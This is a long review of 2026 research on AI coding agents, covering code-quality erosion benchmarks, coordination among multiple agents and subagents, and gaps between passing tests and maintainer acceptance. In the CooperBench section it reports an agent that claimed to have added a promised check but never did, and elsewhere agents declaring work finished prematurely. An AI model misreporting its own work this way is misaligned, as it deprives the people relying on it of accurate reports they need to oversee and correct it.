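*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs in three to eight steps each, 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. At each step, the agent starts a fresh session and continues from its own earlier code, without ever seeing the tests. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the architecture.

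They measured how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = C × √L

L is the number of lines in the function, and C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. The score is the share of total mass in functions with C above 10. Orlanski and colleagues call this "structural erosion", but it doesn't measure dependencies between parts, so "concentrated complexity" would be a more accurate name.

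For example, a bicycle-hire program might have a billing function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16, which gives it a mass of 160. It might also have ten smaller functions, each with 25 lines, a complexity of 4 and a mass of 20. The billing function has 160 of the program's 360 units of mass, or 44%. If an agent adds a new feature to the billing function, increasing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 24, its share rises to 59%. If the agent instead puts the feature in two new functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5, the billing function's share falls to 39%.

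Agents usually squeezed the feature into their existing code. The share of complexity in complicated functions rose in 77% of their runs, and the share of repetitive or needless code rose in 75.5%. In one program, a function by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Carlini's compiler agents also tended to duplicate code. On average, complicated functions held 68% of the complexity in agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 human-written Python repositories.

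Concentrated complexity also rose five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in the human repositories. That comparison isn't very fair, because one step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large, old one. Concentration rose in only 53% of the human repositories, which is somewhat better evidence but has the same problem.

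### Do newer models or better instructions help?

On SlopCodeBench, newer OpenAI models wrote better-organised code. Concentrated complexity fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5. It rose slightly for Anthropic's models, from 70% for Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models tested from each company, so current ones may do better or worse.

Instructions made a larger difference. The basic prompt told agents that they only needed to satisfy the specification. An "anti-slop" prompt also asked them to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and heavy nesting.

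| Model | Concentrated complexity, basic prompt | With anti-slop prompt | Steps solved, basic prompt | With anti-slop prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less concentrated complexity than the average human repository. Much of what SlopCodeBench measures is therefore how agents write when nobody asks for good structure. Orlanski and colleagues stress that the prompt mostly lowered the starting level and didn't stop the increase, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish.

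Agents with the anti-slop prompt solved the same number of later steps as agents without it, or fewer, so there is no sign that better structure made those steps easier. GPT-5.5's drop from 29 solved steps to 18 with the prompt could easily be chance.

The measure of concentrated complexity also predicted very little. Its correlation with success on the next step was practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with the cost of the next step was 0.167, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost. The number of lines in the program had a correlation of 0.502 with cost, accounting for about 25% of the variation. But longer programs tend to come later in a problem, when the tasks may be harder, so this doesn't show that length itself raises the cost.

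### SWE-CI and long maintenance

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, started from code that people had written. Each of their 100 tasks takes an old version of a real Python project and asks agents to bring it up to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another, the programmer, carries them out. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. (The published version now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

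The benchmark's EvoScore is a weighted average of how much of the gap in passing tests the agents have closed after each round. If a is the share closed after round i, the score is

EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Chen and colleagues intend this to reward agents whose early decisions make later work easier. But agents tend to do the easy requirements first, so progress may slow in later rounds only because the hard ones are left.

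Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Even a small risk in each round can produce rates this low, because it adds up over many rounds. An agent that used all 20 rounds and had a 7% chance of causing a regression in each would finish without one only about 23% of the time.

Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so agents are getting better at this kind of maintenance. Their code is still more complicated than people's. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on style conventions, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, a formula that combines several measures of size and complexity.

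### What happened in projects that adopted agents?

Real projects have human reviewers and users, so agents might do less damage there. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 repositories whose files showed that someone had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these with 1,380 similar repositories with no sign of Cursor.

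The study of Cursor adoption used a method called difference-in-differences. If warnings rise by 40 per month in projects that adopt Cursor and by 10 in similar projects that don't, the estimated effect of Cursor is the extra 30. This estimate is valid only if warnings would have followed the same trend in both groups without Cursor. The groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

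| Outcome | Estimated average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29%, with the significant gains only in the first two months |
| Commits per month | No significant effect |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30%, lasting |
| Code complexity | +42%, lasting |
| Share of duplicated lines | No significant effect |

Much of the extra complexity comes from having more code. After adjusting for project size, He and colleagues found that Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. They also found that projects with more complexity and more warnings later added fewer lines. But they doubt that this fully explains why the early gains disappeared, and suggest that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

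*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied the same method to agents that submit changes on their own. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, and again the increases lasted. Only projects with no visible earlier use of AI tools sped up a lot.

Code written by agents seems to lose less structure in repositories with well-developed instructions for them. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) graded repositories on how well developed their agent instructions and settings were. In the least developed group, complexity and warnings rose 1.7 to 2.0 times as much as in the others. The instructions may have helped, but teams that write good instructions probably also review code more carefully, and they may use better models.

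### Does structure matter if agents can rewrite everything?

Engineers value structure largely because people can keep only a small part of a program in mind. An agent can read tens of thousands of lines in minutes and rewrite them almost as easily, so structure may be only a convenience for humans. Programmers don't mind that a compiler's output is unreadable, because they can regenerate it from the source code. If an agent could rebuild a whole program from its specification and tests, the program's structure might matter just as little. He et al. raise a milder doubt, asking whether complexity measures designed for human code suit code that machines write and check.

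*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) gives this objection some support. Trivedi and Schmitt made clean and messy versions of six repositories, keeping each pair's behavior the same, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version. The model passed about as many hidden tests on the clean code (91%) as on the messy code (92%), but on the clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

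Both versions had the same architecture, however, so the experiment tested the effect of untidy code, not of architectural erosion. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose static analyser defined "clean". If anything, their affiliation would favour a result in support of clean code, which makes the equal pass rates more believable.

The objection has two weaknesses. First, rewriting a program safely requires a complete specification or very thorough tests, and old code often contains decisions that nobody wrote down anywhere else. Second, an agent that reads quickly still has to handle every dependency. If a badly structured program requires the same change in 30 places and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 30 right only 74% of the time.

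Constant rewriting would also be expensive for a large program. Suppose a program grows by 1,000 lines with each of 100 changes. An agent that only adds code writes 100,000 lines, while one that rewrites the whole program each time writes about five million. Some owners might accept a fiftyfold increase in cost at current prices, but they would also have to trust a hundred complete rewrites.

### Does an agent's own code make its next change harder?

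The objection can be tested. If structure matters to agents, they should succeed less often at the same change as measured decay rises. A falling score over a long sequence of changes isn't enough to show this. Orlanski and colleagues report that in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code across 98 milestones. Either structural decay or bugs inherited from earlier work could explain the drop.

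Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code.

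The gap came mostly from inherited failures. In about two thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier task, sometimes because the agent had produced no valid change. Agents almost never repaired these failures. When the inherited code passed all its earlier tests, agents completed the new task without breaking those tests 57% of the time on their own code and 54% of the time on the developers' code. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

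Pan and colleagues conclude that any disadvantage from the agent's code itself is at most half a percentage point on their stricter measure, which also requires all the old tests to pass. For the new task alone, their results show that the disadvantage could be up to 3.8 points. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own version of a typical change was 17 lines long, so two small changes can't do much damage to the architecture.

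Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the contents of some functions in real projects, had agents fill them in, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents a further task on either the agent-written version or the original. In 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, agents did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 points.

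The clearest warning sign of failure in the rewritten functions was a subtle change in how they checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the original might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty one. Measures of the functions' length and complexity didn't predict which version would lead to failure, so complicated code didn't appear to be the cause.

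Factors other than how easy the code is to change may explain part of the gap. The tests for the further task came from the original projects, so passing them may require handling errors the way the original does. Models may also have seen the original code in training. Patel and colleagues also left out cases where the agent's version had already solved the further task, which removes some of the agents' best work.

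The results also bear on whether agents will simply rewrite bad code. In the failures examined, agents had rewritten the altered function in only 6.9% of cases and left the alteration unchanged in 85.9%. Nobody had asked the agents to look for such problems, so these figures reflect their default behavior rather than their ability.

Researchers could combine these designs to test directly how erosion affects agents. They could take a large program with written rules about dependencies and make several versions that behave identically but break the rules to different degrees. Agents would then attempt the same changes on every version, with the same budget. If their success rate fell steadily as violations increased, structure would matter to agents as well as to people. If it stayed level even in programs of several hundred thousand lines, agents could do without a clean architecture, so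 keeping one would be a poor milestone.

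## Does adding agents bring the same coordination costs as adding people?

Agents avoid some of the delays that human teams face, such as months of training for new staff. But they still overwrite each other's files and make incompatible decisions. On most of the tasks that researchers tried in 2026, one agent did about as well as a group and cost much less.

### Brooks's law

Brooks's law, stated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who already know the system. Workers also have to keep their decisions consistent with everyone else's, and n workers form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 16 workers form 120 pairs and 32 form 496.

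Suppose each programmer works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each colleague. A team of ten then has 310 hours a week left for programming, a team of 20 has 420, and a team of 30 has only 330. This assumes that everybody has to talk to everybody else, which sensible managers try to prevent by dividing the work. But some work can't be divided, and Brooks compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

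Training newcomers delays a project most near its end. If five programmers have six person-months of work left, they will finish in 1.2 months. If their manager adds three newcomers, who each spend the first month producing nothing and taking up half of an experienced colleague's time, the enlarged team will need 1.3 months. With twelve person-months left, the original five would need 2.4 months and the enlarged team only 2.1, so hiring would help.

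Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded from detailed simulations of software projects that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. Studies of open-source projects disagree about how team size affects productivity. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that output grew faster than the number of contributors, while Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Brooks's law is best read as a warning about adding people late to work whose parts depend closely on each other.

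### Conway's law and its tests

In 1968, Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their communication structures. If one team at the bicycle shop writes billing and another writes reservations, the program will probably have separate billing and reservations parts, with a boundary where the teams seldom talk.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested whether a program's structure reflects the organization that wrote it. They compared pairs of programs that do similar jobs, one written by a single company and the other by a loose community of open-source contributors. The communities' programs were consistently more modular, so a change to one part was less likely to affect others. But people may also choose to run a project as a loose community because its design already divides into fairly independent parts.

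Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008) used dependencies in the code to work out which developers needed to coordinate on each change, then compared this with who actually did. Changes took less time when the two matched. This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether the right pairs talk than to count all possible pairs, as Brooks did.

At Microsoft, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) predicted which components of Windows Vista would be prone to failure from organisational facts alone, such as how many engineers had worked on a component and how many of them had left. About 86% of the components they flagged were failure-prone, a higher share than with measures of the code's complexity. This doesn't prove that messy organisation caused the failures, since difficult components may attract more engineers.

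### What copies of one model don't share

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they can use the same programming languages and tend to write in the same style. But they don't share what each has just read or decided. One copy could change how the bicycle shop's system records unfinished hires while another is writing billing code that relies on the old format.

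*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this ignorance with 652 tasks set in 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add a new feature to the same library. The features are compatible, but both usually require changes to the same code. The agents work on separate copies of the library and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

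Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions and reduced merge conflicts, but they didn't significantly change the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

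Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing and carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported the work was finished, but never added it. Only 26% were failures to pass on information or answer questions.

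In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. More agents presumably also meant more features to get right, so some decline was inevitable. The table compares the results with two simple models fitted to the two-agent result. In one, each feature has an independent chance of failing, and in the other, each pair of agents has an independent chance of clashing, as Brooks's count might suggest.

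| Agents | Pairs | Observed success | If each feature fails independently | If each pair clashes independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | 47% | 10% |

Success fell faster than the extra features alone would explain but more slowly than the number of pairs would suggest. With so few tasks, this is only rough evidence that coordination gets harder as the group grows.

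The setup is harsher than most real teamwork, where human programmers can read each other's unfinished code and repair a merge that goes wrong. Khatua and colleagues contrast the result with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they didn't test any people on the tasks. The models also date from 2025.

### Subagents under a deadline

Commercial coding tools mostly avoid the pairwise communication Brooks described by putting one agent in charge. This main agent starts subagents, gives each a job, and collects the results. Twenty subagents then need only 20 lines of communication, instead of the 190 they would need if every pair communicated. Their pieces of work still depend on each other, so the main agent has to track all the dependencies.

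*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results for this arrangement. The study ran three tools on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without, for 2,124 runs that cost about $20,800 in computing. Codex ran GPT-5.4, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code ran Kimi K3. The table shows the share of tasks each tool solved without and with subagents available.

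| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (single issues) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero (rewriting code in another language) | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo (building a library from a description) | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| LoopsBench (a series of dependent features) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

No tool fully solved a ProgramBench task in either mode. Subagents did the most harm on single issues, where there is little work to divide. They looked most useful on LoopsBench, which requires the most code, and where the average share of tests passed rose by 4.3 percentage points. The evidence for that gain is thin, because Claude Code gained only four of the 28 tasks and lost none, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight.

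The tools used between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many tokens when subagents were available, and the average run took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that a tool solved both with and without subagents, subagents cut the time by at least a fifth in only 46.

Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with subagents available and labelled 804 coordination failures. A third involved shared files or merging, mostly because agents wrote to the same place at once. In one run, two subagents kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder, so one of them unknowingly tested its code on the other's data. Only five of the 804 failures came from agents building parts that had to work together without agreeing on an interface. That is surprisingly few given how often human projects fail this way, though many runs probably ended before any agent had connected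 the parts.

Poor use of time was about as common as trouble with shared files. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences. After 17 minutes, it assigned the tool's commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, on the assumption that they had two hours. Not all of them had finished by the deadline, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests. On another ProgramBench task, Kimi Code assigned 17 subagents to investigate the original program but none to write the new one.

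A human manager might do the same, but the short deadlines make these results a poor guide to long projects. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code passed under 2% of the tests with or without subagents, and their average run lasted about 40 minutes. The comparison is almost no evidence of whether subagents would have helped them finish.

Subagents helped in three situations. The first was when the work split into separate pieces. In a rebuild of the library justext, eight subagents handled packaging and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm, which cut the time from 734 seconds to 468. The second was when two agents attempted the same thing and the main agent combined the better parts of each attempt. The third was when a subagent caught a mistake that the main agent had missed. In the last two situations, the agents benefited from overlapping work, which would count as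 waste under Brooks's arithmetic.

### What do the extra agents contribute?

A group of agents does more work than one agent, so it might score higher only because it costs more. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, therefore compared the two both at equal cost and at the end of their runs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, and ran Codex with and without permission to use subagents. The agents decided when to stop, within a four-hour limit.

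With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average share of hidden tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4% on ProgramBench and from 67.7% to 70.6% on NL2Repo. Runs with subagents cost 3.2 times as much on ProgramBench and 3.8 times as much on NL2Repo. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average.

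Dividing work among subagents speeds up the parts but can delay their integration. Subagents saved time only on NL2Repo, where runs took 19 minutes instead of 27. The tests there check each module separately, so a module can score as soon as an agent has written it. ProgramBench tests the whole program, which can't pass any tests until one file connects the parts. The main agent wrote that file later when it had subagents to manage, and runs took about 40 minutes with or without them.

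The gain was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks, and much of it seems to have come from checking. A single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even when they were narrow. One agent rebuilding skeema, a database tool, had never connected its program to a database. Lyu and colleagues tried adding what was essentially a one-sentence instruction for a single agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing anything.

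| Model | Gain from subagents on 16 hard tasks | Gain from the instruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved most of the gain from subagents and raised the cost by about 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. Both helped GPT-6.1 Sol less because it already worked for much longer before stopping.

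Lyu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of subagents shrinks as single agents improve. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had reported something similar for older models. In that study, a group with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits easily, while every kind of group did worse than one agent on a planning task whose steps depend on each other. Neither task involved building software. The trend in the newer results is uncertain, though, because on the ten hard tasks in the random ProgramBench sample, the median gain from subagents rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

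In longer runs, the effect of adding subagents differed across three programs. Agents were told to continue whenever they stopped, for up to 20 hours alone or usually four hours with subagents. On delta, a tool that displays differences between files, the group ended clearly ahead of the single agent, even at equal cost. On lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets, the results were too close to tell which setup was better. On solar, a compiler, the GPT-5.6 Sol group ended 20 points behind the single agent.

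The delta programs closely match what Conway's law would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines in one file when it worked alone, while the group wrote 22 files. But the group was instructed to give each subagent a module, so Conway's law may explain only part of the difference.

On solar, the group's main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 checks of its own, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the mistake. Most of the tests it failed were ones it had never passed, so this mistake explains only part of the gap. Across all the long runs, two of the 30 with subagents ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of the 38 without.

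An extra run on lua, an interpreter for a small programming language, had a more familiar integration failure. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. The missing access caused 69 of the 76 failures on tests that only the single agent passed.

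### Could a crowd of newcomers have done the same work?

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that agents had become much better at large software tasks whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt expected their 50% time horizon on such tasks to be years to decades by the end of 2026, provided the tasks needed few new ideas.

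A commenter objected that these tasks aren't long in the sense that matters, guessing that a project that takes one person months or a year might not need any worker to stay longer than a few days or a week. The commenter imagined an unlimited supply of programmers who each work on a project for a few days and then leave for good. If the project is to copy an existing program and comes with tests, a newcomer can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing feature, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Enough newcomers would eventually finish the project. They would also make many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover, and would leave code that is hard to maintain.

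This goes further than METR's rule against counting trivially splittable work as one long task. Copying a compiler isn't trivially splittable, since its parts have to work together, but a newcomer may be able to improve the copy without understanding most of it.

The best evidence for the argument comes from another experiment by Lyu and colleagues. They took the programs that single agents had written after 8 to 12 hours and continued the work in two ways. One agent kept its existing conversation, which the tool condensed when it grew too long. The other had its conversation cleared every three hours, so it started each session as a newcomer, with only the files and notes from earlier sessions. The agent with the cleared conversation was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. It finished clearly ahead in one and about level in the other five.

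In the comparison that the newcomers won, the agent with the long memory spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later it passed no more tests than before. The newcomers looked at the whole program again and found other things to fix. On these tasks, hours of accumulated context helped little or not at all. Carlini's compiler agents also worked in short sessions with no memory of earlier ones.

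The test didn't cover the design stage, where continuity may matter most, because the newcomers inherited a program whose design one agent had already settled. It used only three programs, with one or two runs of each kind. Three hours is also a long time for an agent, which can read a whole repository in minutes, so the result can't show how long a human newcomer would have to stay.

Working in parallel is harder for agents than taking turns. When Lyu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol decide when to stop on ProgramBench tasks, the main agent typically started seven to ten subagents, yet its runs took about as long as a single agent's. If the work were easy to share, the group should have finished much sooner. In the long runs, groups were generally ahead after the same amount of time, but they spent several times as much per hour. The lua program went wrong at a boundary that no subagent was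 responsible for, and Carlini's 16 agents were no better than one on the Linux kernel until a person found a way to divide the problem. In CooperBench, agents struggled to combine even two small features when they had no shared code to test. The commenter's newcomers always have a working program and a list of failing tests, which seem to provide much of the coordination.

The argument therefore holds up fairly well when agents work one after another toward a fixed target, and less well when they work at the same time. A direct test would give agents the same project and total budget but clear their memory every half hour, every three hours, or never. The shortest session that still produced a finished program would show how much continuous understanding the project needed, which we can't tell from how long the project would take people.

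Greenblatt broadly accepted the objection but doubted that it makes the successes less important. Agents may be unusually good at picking up a project from written notes, so dividing work into short sessions could hinder them less than it would people. An agent that can handle only a week's worth of a project at a time could still get a lot done if its owner can afford a hundred times the usual amount of labour.

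## How do agents do when no test can tell them they are right?

Agents are much weaker when they have no easy way to check their own work, even on short tasks. In most of the large builds so far, agents got continual feedback on their mistakes. MirrorCode's agents could run two thirds of the tests at any time, and Lean rejected every faulty step in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ordinary projects seldom have checks that reliable, because nobody has written down in full what the program should do.

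Suppose the bicycle shop's owner asks for online reservations. Somebody has to decide how long the shop holds a bicycle for a late customer, and whether a customer who damaged one last month may reserve another. The owner has probably never thought about either question, and some answers depend on facts nobody has until the software is in use, such as how many customers turn up late. This is one reason requirements kept changing on the large projects that Curtis and colleagues studied in 1988.

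### Naur's theory building

Even a finished program doesn't record everything its makers knew. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world. He called this understanding a theory. Programmers who have it can explain what each part of the program is for and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how to fit in a new request, because they notice which existing feature it resembles. Naur thought no documentation could replace this last ability, because its writers can't foresee every request.

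In Naur's main example, a second group of programmers set out to extend a compiler. They had the complete code, full documentation and advice from the original group, but they still proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's structure, even though that structure already offered a simple way to do the job. The original group spotted the problem at once. Other programmers later took over without that advice, and after ten years their additions had made the original structure largely useless.

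Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, and that nobody can truly revive it from its text. He based this strong conclusion on a couple of anecdotes. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, agents that started afresh every three hours, with only files and notes, did at least as well as agents with a long memory. But those agents could run the program they were copying, so they didn't need to know why it was designed that way. An agent that adds reservations to the shop's old billing system has no finished version to copy, so it is in much the same position as Naur's second group.

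### Who can check the work?

In the April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorted tasks into three kinds by how easily someone can check the result. The bicycle shop could have tasks of all three kinds.

| Who can easily check the result | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent itself, while it works | Copy the old billing program, which the agent can run on any hire |
| Only the people who train or grade the agent | Write a billing program from a description, for an owner who will grade it with fifty bills the agent can't see |
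| Nobody | Design a reservation page that customers find simple |

Greenblatt thought that agents' performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, whether the agent can find out how it is doing along the way matters more than whether a computer can score the finished work.

Checks that are easy to run help by keeping mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and the agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of them. Without checks, it finishes with no serious mistakes only 13% of the time. If checks reveal 95% of the mistakes and the agent can repair all of those, it produces a sound program 90% of the time. For a 1,000-step project, the checks would have to reveal 99.5% of the mistakes to achieve the same success rate. So an agent with fairly poor judgement can still finish a long project if it keeps finding and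 repairing its mistakes.

Greenblatt suggested having the agent write tests first and then improve the program against them, perhaps with several agents writing tests separately. This works when good tests are easy to write and the failures show what needs fixing. An agent can't write a test for how long the shop should hold a late customer's bicycle, because it doesn't have the answer.

Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models, since they can reward correct answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up on skills that are harder to check.

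Greenblatt guessed that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, and acknowledged having expected it to be about four times as long. The guess applies only to tasks that need few new ideas. It is far less reliable than METR's measurements because it is based on watching a handful of projects.

### Months of useful work, badly prioritised

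Greenblatt's evidence included two software projects that would each take roughly 3 to 30 person-years. Both were easy to check. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures of success to use and what infrastructure to build on, then let the agents work largely on their own.

The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce a program that was impressive but mostly worse than the best free one of its type. On the most generous estimate, the agents did a year's work on a three-year project, or about a third of the job.

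The code quality was low, though Greenblatt later found ways of running the agents that would probably have made most of the code acceptable. The agents prioritized poorly and tended to declare themselves finished before trying any difficult improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered, tell them to keep going, and repeat an instruction to clean up their code. These problems didn't ruin the work, because the agents could always make another pass. Greenblatt thought that 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, since many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

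A third task was to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily. It too was easy to check, yet the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. An agent can use checks to learn that an idea has failed, but it still has to find a better one. These agents were bad at finding ideas or choosing between them, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

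When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The agents made questionable choices or mistook bad work for good. They could still do pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, partly because Greenblatt had them work far more thoroughly than a person would, including on things of little value.

These are one person's estimates, and outsiders can't verify them because Greenblatt didn't name the two software projects. The models are also at least eight months old. But the pattern is believable because it favors neither side of the argument. The agents did an enormous amount of work but were poor at deciding what to do next.

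### What do tests miss?

A program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, measured this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the programmers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could accept unchanged.

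| Problem | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the average task themselves, so the agent's work still had some value. But only four of the solutions METR read had passed, and all four were rejected. Even if a project would accept half of such solutions, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in 16.

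A larger study from March 2026 gives a better estimate. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the solutions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had long since accepted, and they didn't know which changes were by AI.

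The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. To correct for noise in the reviews, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

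Some of the rejected solutions merely had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. Acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only the leading models.

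METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas people usually get comments and try again. The agents also had to meet standards that nobody had stated, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Both studies tested older models, so their failure rates may not hold for a late-2026 agent. Going by the 68% figure, human reviewers disagree with one another about a third of the time on work that was good enough to use, so a person isn't a perfect substitute for a test.

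### Building from a vague request

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, tested whether agents can ask about requirements a project's owner has left out, as a good programmer would. For each of 480 open-source programs in 12 languages, they wrote a complete list of requirements, then cut it down to a short, vague request. The requests averaged about 280 tokens, compared with about 6,800 for the full requirements.

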